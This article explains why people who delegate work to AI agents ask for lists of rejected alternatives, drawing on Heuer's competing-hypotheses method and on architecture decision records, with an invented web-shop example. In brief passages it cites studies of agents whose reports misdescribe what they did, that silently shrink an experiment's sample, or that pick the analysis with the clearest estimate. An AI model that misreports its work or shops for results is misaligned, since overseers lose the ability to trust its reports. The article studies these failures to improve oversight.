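# Requiring AI agents to present rejected alternatives and competing hypotheses

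## What a list of rejected alternatives is and why ask an agent for one

A list of rejected alternatives records what else the author of a piece of work considered and why they rejected it. People who delegate work to AI agents can require one as part of the finished work. An agent that recommends a supplier must then name the suppliers it rejected, and an agent that explains a fault must name the explanations it ruled out. The practice borrows from two older ones. Intelligence analysts use the analysis of competing hypotheses, which scores each piece of evidence against every explanation in a matrix. Software engineers write architecture decision records, short documents that state a design choice and often the options the team rejected.

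### Agents, deliverables and judgment calls

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, says that a chatbot answers a question and waits, while Claude Code reads files, runs commands and makes changes as the user watches, redirects it or walks away. The deliverable is the finished work the agent hands over to the user, such as a report, an analysis or a code change.

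An agent can make many decisions before it delivers its work. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One had seen an agent drop promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another discovered by accident that the agent had capped an experiment's sample at 20 instead of 2,000.

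A careful checker can find a plain error, such as a wrong sample size. A judgment call is harder to find because the evidence allows more than one defensible choice. The code runs and the figures add up, but an equally defensible choice would have changed the conclusion. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries about an analysis that looks sound but depends on judgment calls "its author barely considered".

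In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much such choices can change a result. They gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and let the agents decide the rest of the analysis. Of nearly 5,000 runs across three datasets, a separate AI auditor rejected about a third for clear methodological failures. The remaining 3,303 runs still disagreed. On whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more television news, analyses that passed the audit differed even on the direction of the effect. The differences came from ordinary decisions, such as how many other variables to control for and how to combine survey years.

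Often nobody makes these decisions on purpose. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had an agent estimate average effects from survey data. When the agent worked in R, it reported effects for individuals on every run, and when it worked in Python, it reported effects for the population. Neither is wrong, but the choice depended on the popular software libraries in each language rather than on the research question. In a separate reanalysis, modelling choices changed the headline figure by up to 100%.

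Wording can do the same. In one experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the researchers kept the medical data the same but called the exposure a vaccine, alcohol, or just "exposure X". The vaccine results differed from the other two, but moved closer to them when the prompt specified which effect to estimate. So a user who already knows which analysis is right should say so in the instructions, though this doesn't cover choices the user did not anticipate.

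*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. A teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The agent's price matches the website, so the teacher has the agent buy the tickets. At the door, the aquarium adds a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for the question the teacher asked, but only the teacher knew where the children lived, and nothing in the answer indicated that this affected the price.

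A list of rejected alternatives is useful even when the user can read the trace, the step-by-step log of what the agent did, because in practice people read traces badly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people work with a web-browsing agent. The participants found its log wordy and repetitive. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In the follow-up studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. A trace also records only what the agent did, so even a careful reader won't find in it the sources the agent never opened or the approaches it never tried.

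### A worked example: the web shop

The following example is invented. A web shop's sales have fallen, and its manager asks an agent to explain the fall and recommend a fix. The agent has access to the shop's order records, its visitor statistics and the history of changes to its software. It hands over this:

> **Why orders fell in March, and what to do**
>
> Orders fell 18%, from 220 a day in the two weeks before 3 March to 180 a day in the two weeks from that date. On 3 March the shop released an update to its checkout. Before the release, 62% of the customers who opened the checkout went on to pay. Since then 51% have. Neither the number of visitors nor the number who opened the checkout changed. A fault in the update caused the fall. I recommend undoing the update today. The shop still has the previous version, and restoring it takes about an hour.

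The figures are right and the advice is reasonable. Now suppose the manager had required the discarded items too. The deliverable would go on:

> I discarded a seasonal dip as the explanation. Orders also fell in the same two weeks last year, but only by 4%, and the number of visitors fell with them. This year visitor numbers held steady. I also rejected patching the update. A patch would keep the gift-card payments that the update introduced, while undoing the update removes them. But the developers have not found the fault and expect a patch to take three to five days, and the shop loses about 40 orders each day it waits.

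Suppose the manager also has a gift-card promotion starting the next morning, which isn't in the agent's data. With the short version, the manager approves the fix and learns about the gift-card problem from angry customers. The long version's paragraph on the patch, which takes perhaps fifteen seconds to read, lets the manager object before anyone touches the checkout, or at least postpone the promotion.

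The two additions concern different questions. The faulty update and the seasonal dip are competing hypotheses, or rival explanations of the same facts, and the reader has to judge which is true. Patching is a rejected alternative, a course of action the agent could have taken and reports having turned down, and it bears on what to do. Steady visitor numbers are evidence against a seasonal dip whoever owns the shop. But choosing between undoing the update and patching it also depends on how much someone values gift cards compared with 40 orders a day, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the choice. Competing hypotheses can also both be true, since a shop can have a slow season and a broken checkout in the same fortnight, whereas it cannot both remove the update and keep it.

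Many tasks call for only competing explanations or only rejected options. An agent asked why a server crashed should list possible explanations, and an agent choosing between two well-documented databases should list the options. The web shop needs both, because the recommendation depends on the diagnosis. If the season caused the drop in orders, neither undoing the update nor patching would help, and even a careful comparison of the two fixes would address the wrong problem. Undoing the update would also test the diagnosis quickly, since orders should recover within a day or so if the update was at fault. That is a decent argument for undoing it, but the agent did not give it.

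A worse omission is that the long version doesn't mention the company that processes the shop's card payments. If that company had started to decline more cards in the same week, visitor numbers would have held steady and fewer customers would have completed a payment, just as the report describes, but undoing the update would not have helped. The seasonal dip was an easier explanation to rule out. A list can only include alternatives the agent thought of, and Nesta ran into this limit with real data. Its analysts had concluded that the data in the reanalysis violated core assumptions of the model, but no run of the agent reached that conclusion.

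### Three purposes

People ask for such lists to make the agent think better, to let a reader check the choice, and to inform whoever works on the matter later. They often don't distinguish between these reasons.

One reason to require rejected alternatives is the hope that an agent will think better if it has to look for a rival to its explanation. In the web shop, the agent might check last year's order records because of the requirement. To get this benefit, the agent has to compare the explanations before it settles on an answer, but the manager doesn't have to read the list. Comparing the agent's conclusions with and without the requirement would show whether it works.

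A list of rejected alternatives helps the reader check an agent's choices. If an expert who hands work to an agent never learns that there was a decision, it is doubtful that the expert still makes the decisions that matter, which is the usual assumption according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, analysts mostly went along with whichever option a coin flip had made their agent favour. A participant in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) complained that the agent explained each step but never why it had picked one option when "there were multiple options". Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Among other things, they worried about tools that retrieve only the studies favouring a preferred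 hypothesis, and Ai2 concludes that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out.

Readers mostly do not supply the alternatives themselves. In the user study for *Agentic Path Maps*, 48 people with some statistical training reviewed AI-generated analyses and then said what they would try next. Six named a specific alternative variable or model. Ten more wanted to change the variables or the model but did not say to what. The people who delegate the most may also be the least able to notice a problem. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same data-science assessment and the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions.

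A list for checking should be short and contain the alternatives that would change the outcome. It need not be a history of the agent's thinking. If the agent came up with the patch only after choosing to undo the update, the remark about gift cards is just as useful to the manager, as long as the agent does not present it as part of how it decided. Turner suggests putting the request in the file of standing instructions that many coding agents read at the start of a job, so that the agent makes its choices explicit and explains why a competent analyst might choose differently. *Everything but the Software* (2026) proposes, but does not test, a procedure that asks more of the human, who would record the alternatives and their own reasons before accepting the agent's recommendation.

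A list of rejected alternatives also helps a colleague or another agent who picks up the work months later. Suppose that in September a developer at the web shop wants gift-card payments back and finds the old update sitting unused. From the long deliverable, the developer learns that the update probably contains a fault that nobody had located in March. The short one gives the date of the update and the advice to undo it, so the developer may well switch it on again. *Work Agents* (2026) describes software that records each of an agent's decisions with its goal, its constraints and references to the evidence, so that somebody can check the decision afterwards. For work that changes hands, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that progress records keep established results, with their evidence, separate from the checks still to do. Similarly,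 in the *Atlas* workspace, the agent closes some abandoned directions with a stated reason and defers others, which stay open for anyone who wants to return to them. A manager with one decision to make can ignore that difference, but it matters to a successor because a direction that failed and one that the agent ran out of time to explore call for opposite next steps.

A list can easily serve one purpose and fail another. If an agent weighs the patch carefully but hands over only the short version, its judgment doesn't suffer, but the manager learns nothing about the gift cards. An appendix of thirty discarded ideas may save the September developer a week but make the one line the manager needed hard to find. An agent that settles on the update at once, then writes a paragraph about the season only because it was told to, has not thought any better, but last year's figures are real and the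 manager can look them up.

### The dispute

Some people think the list exposes bad judgment, because a weak reason is easier to spot when it is written down than when the choice goes unmentioned. One researcher in the *Atlas* interviews wanted the list for this reason, and expected the agent to say when it could have gone five ways and picked one as a matter of taste. Others think the agent makes its choice first and adds the list for show. They can cite *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which found that when agents depart from their original plan, their reports still drift toward it. An agent that misdescribes what it did may also misdescribe what it considered. Still others think an alternative counts only if the agent tried it, and Bertran and colleagues accordingly want AI-generated analyses to come with the results of the other defensible analyses. But an agent can try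 the alternatives and still choose badly among them. One agent described in *Inference after coding agents* (2026) ran the same regression on six welfare-related outcomes and, according to its logs, chose one because "it has the clearest negative estimate".

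## The intelligence analyst's case for testing rival explanations

The web shop's agent blamed the checkout update because orders fell when it went live. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought intelligence analysts usually reason this way too. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, presents the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as a remedy.

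The chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, first describes the habit Heuer wanted to break, in which an analyst picks the answer that intuitively seems most likely and checks whether the available information supports it. If it does, the analyst looks no further. Otherwise, the analyst either dismisses the information as misleading or repeats the process with another answer. Decision analysts call this satisficing, or taking the first solution that seems satisfactory.

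Heuer (2007), in *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, granted that satisficing saves time and "works most of the time". It fails when several explanations fit the same evidence, which is usually the case. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can tell little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. An analyst can collect many such items, all consistent with the favoured explanation, and grow very confident without having ruled anything out.

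Heuer recommends judging each item of evidence against all the hypotheses at once, and trying to refute hypotheses instead of confirming them. A fact that fits an explanation cannot prove it, since the same fact may fit a rival equally well, but a single fact that clearly conflicts with an explanation may be enough to reject it. Few people can keep five hypotheses and all the evidence in their heads, so the analyst writes the comparison down as a matrix.

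Heuer concluded that if analysts reach judgments by eliminating rivals, a written argument is "incomplete unless it also discusses alternative judgments that were considered" and why the analyst rejected them. The same applies to an AI agent's deliverable. Heuer knew that analysts seldom did this because alternatives make a report longer and less persuasive, and because the reader might come to like one of the rejected ideas. A manager with a gift-card promotion starting the next morning would want to see the agent's rejected alternatives mainly in case one of them looks better than the agent's choice.

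### The failures that led to a rule

Heuer's favourite example is India's nuclear test of 1998. Shortly before it, the US intelligence community had concluded that there was no indication India would test in the near term. Its analysts assumed they would see any preparations, as they had in 1995 and 1996, when India did little to hide them and then cancelled under US pressure. In 1998 they should also have considered the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding it. The lack of visible preparations was not evidence against this hypothesis, because analysts would also see nothing if the preparations were well hidden. Heuer advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to first ask whether such evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true.

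The advice is good, but the claim about 1998 benefits from hindsight. Heuer writes that concealment "would certainly have been" among the hypotheses, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that analysts would have included it.

The rules for analysts changed because of two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a popular explanation of the Iraq error. Fleisher and Bensoussan (2007), in *Analysis of Competing Hypothesis*, cite a 2005 official report that faulted analysts for not considering alternative hypotheses. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, cite a 2004 Senate report that reached a similar conclusion, but add in a footnote that such anecdotal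 evidence may itself be an example of confirmation bias.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set common analytic standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015. The revised version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), cites the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 among its legal authorities. Under the directive, analytic products should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is significant, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have a large impact. Analysts should address matters such as an alternative's assumptions and likelihood, and name indicators that would make it more or less likely. A later amendment makes agency heads responsible for annual training in the standards.

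The directive does not prescribe ACH or any other matrix, and it lets analysts fit the standards to a product's purpose and deadline. It also calls for a clear main message up front, so an analyst who has considered four explanations must still say which one is probably right.

### Heuer's eight steps

Each step of Heuer's procedure can leave something on the page for a reader to check.

1. List the hypotheses. Heuer wants a group of people with different backgrounds to name every possibility before anyone judges them, though he thinks more than seven may be unmanageable. He separates hypotheses that are merely unproven, with no evidence for them, from those that are disproved, with evidence against them, and he keeps the unproven ones alive. A reader who gets this list can look for an explanation that is missing.
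2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. The list includes the analyst's own assumptions, and also whatever ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but isn't. A reader can then challenge an assumption that would otherwise have stayed in the analyst's head.
3. Draw up the matrix, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one row at a time and marks whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant to it. Someone who disagrees can point to a single cell.
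4. Refine the matrix. The analyst rewords, merges or adds hypotheses and removes evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart. Heuer keeps the removed items in a separate list, so a reader can see that the analyst knew of them.
5. Work down the columns and try to refute each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is provisionally the most likely. If the analyst disagrees with the resulting order, some factor that matters is missing from the matrix and should go in, where the reader can see it too.
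6. Test how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, in case one of them is wrong, misleading or open to another reading. This gives the reader a short list of things to recheck, ideally in the original sources.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is. Heuer points out that "probably true" can mean anything from 55% to 85%, which leaves a large chance of being wrong. With figures for the alternatives, a reader can prepare a fallback.
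8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken. The reader knows what to watch for, and the analyst will find it harder to explain such an event away.

According to Heuer, many CIA users came to prefer using the matrix to find where they and their colleagues disagreed, rather than to reach a judgment. Two analysts who argue about a conclusion may discover that they differ on one piece of evidence, and arguing about a cell in the matrix is less personal. A manager who receives work from an agent can use the matrix in the same way. Heuer also claimed that the procedure raises the odds of a right answer, but later experiments have found little support for this.

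### The web shop in a matrix

Suppose the web shop's agent is weighing whether the update broke the checkout or the dip is seasonal. To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the visitor figures and last year's orders and uses three other items of evidence. For analysts who want numbers, Heuer suggests estimating, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The probabilities here are invented.

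| Evidence | Probability if the update is at fault | Probability if the dip is seasonal | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drop began within an hour of the update | 0.9 | 0.05 | Seasonal dip |
| No customer complained | 0.3 | 0.6 | Faulty update |
| Sales had risen the month before | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

A seasonal dip could begin at any hour, so it is unlikely to begin just after the release. A broken checkout normally brings complaints, so the lack of complaints counts against the update as the cause. Each explanation therefore has one inconsistency, so they tie on a simple count.

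Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a different answer. If the update is at fault, the probability of seeing all three items is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135. If the dip is seasonal, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015. The evidence is therefore nine times as probable if the update is at fault. An agent that considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a faulty update at 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.015), or 90%. An intelligence analyst would call this "very likely", the term Directive 203 assigns to probabilities of 80% to 95%.

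The calculation also shows what makes evidence diagnostic, meaning much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. The timing favours the update by 0.9 to 0.05, or 18 to 1. The silence favours the season by 2 to 1. The earlier rise in sales is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it doesn't help the manager choose between them, and it wouldn't even if both probabilities were 0.99. This is easy to see in a matrix, and the agent would remove the evidence at step 4, although "sales were growing until the update" would sound persuasive in a report.

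Step 6 is easy to carry out here. Without the timing, the silence is the only diagnostic evidence left, and the seasonal explanation is favored 2 to 1. The whole case against the update therefore depends on two timestamps, and someone should check that the order log and the release log use the same clock.

### Objections and replies

Counting can produce a tie even when the evidence favors one hypothesis nine to one, because it gives an 18-to-1 item the same weight as a 2-to-1 item. Heuer anticipated this problem. He called the count "only a rough ranking" because some evidence matters more and a single mark cannot express how badly it conflicts with a hypothesis. He also insisted that the matrix only helps the analyst, who makes the decision. Some early instruction in ACH left out the arithmetic altogether. Cheikes and colleagues gave their participants no rule for combining the cells, in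 line with the published presentations of the method.

Later software added some of the missing weight. *ACH0* (Heuer, Good and colleagues, 2004) describes a program with two grades of inconsistency and three weights for evidence. Its counting version adds one point against a hypothesis for an ordinary inconsistency and two for a strong one. If the agent marks the timing as strongly inconsistent with a seasonal dip, the seasonal dip has two points against it and the update has one, which breaks the tie.

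The program's other version multiplies a hypothesis's score by 0.85 for each ordinary inconsistency and by about 0.72 for each strong one, then scales the scores to add up to 1. On the web shop's evidence, this gives the update a score of 54%. Giving the timing the highest weight and the silence the lowest raises that only to 64%. The harshest mark cuts a score roughly in half, whereas the timing ought to cut the season's odds by a factor of 18. The weighted versions therefore rank the right hypothesis first but can't give overwhelming evidence its full weight. Heuer and colleagues warn that the program cannot provide accurate probabilities.

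Counting also discards evidence that only mildly favours one hypothesis. An item might have a probability of 0.9 if the update is at fault and 0.4 if the dip is seasonal. Most people would call it consistent with both, so it would score nothing. Three independent items like this would together favour the update by more than 11 to 1, but the count would still be zero on each side. Heuer's preference for refutation makes most sense when the evidence would be nearly impossible under one hypothesis. Otherwise, evidence against one of two rivals is evidence for the other, and an analyst seems to have little reason to count only the evidence against.

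Dhami, Belton and Mandel point out that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, when the hypotheses were not equally likely at the outset. Suppose the shop releases an update every week and almost none of them break anything, so that a seasonal dip was nine times as likely before the evidence. The nine-to-one evidence for the update then makes the two explanations equally likely, at 50% each. An analyst can enter the shop's good record with updates as a row of the matrix, since step 2 allows assumptions, but the method doesn't require it. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) rebuilds the matrix as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities. One advantage is that the user has to state how likely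 each hypothesis was at the start.

Counting and multiplying both mislead when pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose the agent adds a fourth row because the card-payment records also show a drop within an hour of the update. Every order comes with a payment, so the agent has recorded the same fact twice. Multiplying by 18 again gives odds of 162 to 1, or more than 99%, for the update. Counting also goes wrong, because there are now two inconsistencies against the season and one against the update. Heuer and colleagues concede that dependent items can make the program's guidance misleading. A Bayesian network can correct for this with an intermediate variable, here the actual fall in completed purchases, placed between the explanation and the two records of the fall. Valtorta and colleagues consider the failure to account for dependence particularly serious for rumours and deception.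 An agent that researches on the web faces a similar problem whenever ten pages repeat one press release.

Heuer and colleagues defend using pluses and minuses instead of probabilities on the grounds that mathematically sound methods need a great many conditional probabilities, which analysts seldom have, and that people do not consistently use impractical methods. The web shop example partly supports them. The 0.05 probability that a seasonal dip would happen to begin within the hour is a guess, and if the true figure is 0.2, the probability that the update is the cause falls from 90% to 69%. An AI agent can fill a table with probabilities in seconds, but speed does not make its guesses more accurate, and a manager may trust "90%" more than a minus sign.

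The calculation compares only the explanations that someone has listed. A third possibility for the web shop is that orders have not fallen at all. The updated checkout passes every order to the warehouse but leaves some out of the records that the agent reads. The recorded drop would then probably begin with the update (0.9), and customers would probably have nothing to complain about (0.9). With 0.5 for the earlier rise in sales, the product is 0.405, three times the figure for a broken checkout. If all three explanations were equally likely at the start, the same evidence now gives faulty records a probability of 73%, the broken checkout 24% and the season 3%. The earlier figure of 90% was correct only on the assumption that one of the two listed explanations was true. Undoing the update would not expose the mistake, because the recorded orders would recover whether the checkout or the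 records were at fault.

As Dellsén explains in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Bas van Fraassen objected to inferring the best available explanation because we may have no reason to think any of the available ones is true. Philosophers call this the bad lot objection. Some reply by restating the inference more modestly, and others argue that the objection is confused.

Heuer offers practical safeguards against overlooking an explanation. A varied group proposes hypotheses at step 1, more can be added at step 4, and none is dropped merely because nothing supports it yet. An agent working alone has no varied group, although its user can add a hypothesis after seeing the list. A column headed "something else" doesn't help much, since nobody can say how probable the evidence is under an unspecified cause. Evidence that is improbable under the leading explanation is a better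 cue to look for others. If the checkout is broken, the probability of the customers' silence is only 0.3, which is a reason to ask what would make silence normal.

### What an agent's report would contain

Applied to an AI agent, the method asks for the matrix, the items that decided the matter, and whatever would reverse the conclusion. The manager needn't read the matrix first, or at all. With the third explanation included, the web shop's agent might put this at the top:

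> I recommend leaving the update in place for now, because orders may not have fallen. The most likely explanation (about 73%) is that the new checkout leaves some orders out of our records. It may instead be turning customers away (24%). A seasonal dip is very unlikely (3%), because the drop began within an hour of the release. These figures assume that all three explanations were equally likely at the start. I favour a fault in the records because no customer has complained, but if complaints go to a mailbox that nobody reads, a broken checkout is just as likely. Asking the warehouse how many parcels it has sent since 3 March would settle it. If that number has fallen too, I recommend undoing the update today.

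This takes the manager perhaps half a minute to read, and it gives them a phone call to make instead of a confident recommendation. They can also challenge any figure in it. For example, a manager who knows that the shop tests its record-keeping before each release can lower the 73% without repeating the analysis. The parcels are a good test because the two leading explanations predict different results.

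Developers have started building parts of this method into AI systems. *Before the Action* (2026) includes ACH in a set of written analytical skills for language models. The model fills in a matrix, marking each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable for each hypothesis, and ranks highest the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. On the web shop's original three rows, it could reach the same tie. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) proposes a diagnostic system that considers competing causes and looks for evidence to distinguish them. The system's records explain the chosen diagnosis and keep the alternatives it left unresolved.

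Without such help, agents seem to have much the same weakness that Heuer saw in analysts. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined 6,596 experiments that AI agents ran before committing to a diagnosis of a fault. Only 24.1% of the experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. The agents usually came across distinguishing evidence anyway, and early enough to act on it, with a median of 16 experiments still to run, but they barely used it. One agent committed to its diagnosis despite having the evidence against it. A matrix might not have changed that agent's mind, but an accurate one would have shown the reader a row that contradicted the diagnosis.

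## The software engineer's case for recording options turned down

Heuer wrote for readers who must decide whether to accept a judgment. Software engineers more often write for whoever takes over the work, such as the web-shop developer who finds an unused checkout update in September. That developer can't learn from the code why the update is unused, because code contains only the options somebody chose.

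### Nygard's template and its successors

Michael Nygard described this problem in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, a 2011 post on the website of the software company Cognitect. Newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling decision can only accept or reverse it blindly. Accepting it is harmless while the decision is sound, but circumstances change, and a team that has accepted too many decisions without understanding them becomes afraid to change anything. Reversing it can damage a project before anyone notices, for example if the decision supported a requirement that nobody has tested yet.

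Nygard's remedy was the architecture decision record (ADR), a text file of one or two pages that the team keeps with the code. Each record covers one significant decision and has five fields. The title is a short noun phrase. The context describes the forces affecting the decision, including political and social ones, in neutral language. The decision is a full sentence that begins "We will". The status is "proposed" until the stakeholders agree and "accepted" afterwards. The consequences field lists the bad results as well as the good. A team that reverses a decision keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

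None of the template's five fields is for alternatives, though a writer could mention a rejected option under context. Nygard's post, itself laid out as an ADR, explains why large documents fail but doesn't list the other formats he could have chosen. His evidence for the format was slight. A few projects had used it for about three months, and the six to ten developers who passed through them all said they appreciated the context.

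Fuller templates already existed. According to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), richer frameworks give more help with alternatives and trade-offs, but teams chose Nygard's format because it was easy to adopt. Markdown Architectural Decision Records (MADR), a template from 2017, restored a place for alternatives. As its co-creator Olaf Zimmermann explains in *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022), the writer lists the candidates under "Considered Options", with the chosen one first. A later section gives arguments for and against each, in the form "Good, because" and "Bad, because".

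Zimmermann warns against pseudo-alternatives, which could not have solved the problem. In his example from *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)* (2023), a team picks the database PostgreSQL, and the only other option in its record is to write a database system from scratch. Real options can also get little discussion. In his own sample MADR record, Zimmermann names three ways to divide up a system, rejects two of them in one sentence, and leaves out the section on pros and cons.

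### A record for the web shop

Suppose the manager phoned the warehouse, which confirmed that it was sending fewer parcels, and then decided to undo the update. An invented record in the style of MADR might look like this:

> **ADR 14: Return to the old checkout**
>
> **Status:** Accepted, 17 March.
>
> **Context:** Since the 3 March update, the share of customers who open the checkout and go on to pay has fallen from 62% to 51%. We lose about 40 orders a day. The developers have not found the fault.
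>
> **Considered options:** Undo the update, or patch it.
>
> **Decision:** We will undo the update, because we can do it within an hour.
>
> **Undo the update:** Good, because orders should recover within a day or so. Bad, because customers can no longer pay with gift cards.
>
> **Patch the update:** Good, because gift cards keep working. Bad, because a patch takes three to five days and we lose about 40 orders a day until it is ready.
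>
> **Revisit:** When someone has time to look for the fault.

Nygard's five fields would have protected the September developer from both blind choices, because they cover the fault and the loss of gift cards. The list of options adds that the team rejected the patch only because of the delay. By September the old checkout is working and a five-day repair would lose no orders, so that reason no longer applies and the developer can start with the patch. A note that the team had rejected a patch, without the reason, would have discouraged the developer from trying it.

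### Parnas and Clements on faking it

A team may well write a record like this one after it has settled the matter. David Parnas and Paul Clements defended this practice in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986). They argued that nobody derives software from its requirements in orderly steps, because customers don't know exactly what they want, facts that emerge halfway through force designers to backtrack, and designers arrive with favourite ideas. They still advised designers to follow the ideal process as closely as they can and to produce the documents it would have produced.

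They point to mathematicians, who polish a proof until it looks very different from the first one they found. Readers, they wrote, are "interested in the truth of the theorem, not the process of discovering it". This is a good argument when the reader can check the reasons. Anyone can verify that undoing the update takes an hour, no matter when the team thought of that reason. The argument is weaker when the choice depends on what someone values, such as gift cards over lost orders.

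The argument also fails if the reader wants to know how the author decides things. An option the agent thought of only while writing the record can still help the September developer, but it misleads a manager who reads the record as proof of careful deliberation and therefore approves the agent's next recommendation without checking it.

Parnas and Clements had maintainers rewrite the documents after each change as if the new design had been the original one, whereas Nygard keeps superseded records. But Parnas and Clements also made a policy of recording every alternative they had considered and rejected, with their reasons for considering and rejecting it. These records are claims about what happened, and polishing them does not make them true. On a strict reading, an option that someone first thought of during the write-up doesn't belong in the list.

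They thought that documentation written at the end because a rule demands it is usually poor, partly because people who have lived with a system for years take its major decisions for granted and write down small details instead. In their own process, designers do their work by writing the documents, and no decision counts until it is in them. Their evidence was one organisation that tested the A-7E aircraft's software and was still using the requirements document years later to choose tests. This shows that careful documentation can last, but a requirements document describes what software must do, so it is weak evidence about whether rejected designs are worth recording.

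### Records by agents, for agents

A coding agent can make too many routine choices for anyone to write up by hand. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) adapts the architecture decision record (ADR) to these choices, generating records with explicit alternatives while a language model writes code. *AgenticAKM* (2026) describes agents that search a project's past ADRs and draft new ones, under headings such as title, context, decision and consequences. Participants in the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* already had AI write their ADRs, but they insisted that the judgment behind the rationale be human.

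Timing matters more with agents, because an agent can carry out its decision minutes after making it. Nygard's "proposed" status suits this well, since the web shop's agent could file its record as proposed and wait for the manager to accept it before changing the checkout. If the agent wrote the same record an hour after undoing the update, the record would help only the September developer.

Some evidence supports putting decisions in writing before an agent starts. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) reports a trial in which one configuration of a coding agent retrieved the team's recorded decisions, generated a specification, and could consult the records as it worked. It followed the team's decisions 49 percentage points more often than a configuration that had only the code. Most of the gain came on decisions that nobody could have inferred from the code. But the trial had only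 eight tasks and did not separate the effect of the old records from that of the new specification.

In March 2026, *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) made the more radical proposal of keeping rejected alternatives in commit messages instead of separate files. Commit messages are the short notes that developers attach to each set of changes they save in the version-control system Git. Most summarise the change, which a reader can see anyway. Lore adds optional labelled lines for things like constraints, the author's confidence, what the author did not test, and instructions to whoever edits the code next. A line that begins "Rejected:" gives an alternative and the reason against it.

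Stetsenko's sample message accompanies a fix to a program that logged users out when their login tokens expired during long operations. Its two "Rejected:" lines cover extending the tokens' life to 24 hours, which would violate a security policy, and renewing them in the background on a timer, which would create a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two operations finishes first. The web shop's equivalent might read "Rejected: Patch the update | fault not found, 40 orders lost per day". Before editing a file, an agent would run a command that collects the messages for that file, so that it does not retry options already rejected.

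The main advantage is that a commit message stays with the change it describes, while separate ADR files often go out of date as the code changes. The agent also has its reasons available when it commits, so people only need to review them. Stetsenko concedes that people may approve poor records without reading them, and that ADRs are still better for decisions that affect a whole system. A harder problem is that commit messages can't be edited, so they preserve reasons that no longer apply. If the company relaxes its security policy, the message will still list the old policy as the reason for rejecting longer-lived tokens. Lore includes a command that lists constraints that may be out of date, but someone then has to decide whether each one still applies.

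The case for Lore is so far only an argument, because the paper reports no trial. Stetsenko proposes one in which two teams would work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one without. The measures would include how often someone suggests an approach the team has already rejected, which would directly test whether recording rejected alternatives saves work.

### How teams use the records they have

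*Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) found that adoption of ADRs in public GitHub repositories was low but rising every year. About half the repositories with ADRs had only one to five, which suggests that many teams tried the idea and stopped. Most used Nygard's template, which has no field for alternatives. There seems to be no published count of how many ADRs discuss alternatives anyway.

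Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, re-examined 921 repositories from the earlier research, containing 5,800 ADRs. About 63% of the records had the status "accepted" or an equivalent from the start. The researchers conclude that these records bypassed the deliberation that ADRs should capture. That may be too harsh, since a team can argue for a week in meetings before writing the record. But the status does mean that most of the records came after the decision, so nobody could have used them to object to it. The researchers also found mostly small correlations between the features of a project's ADRs and measures of its quality, such as how long it takes to resolve issues.

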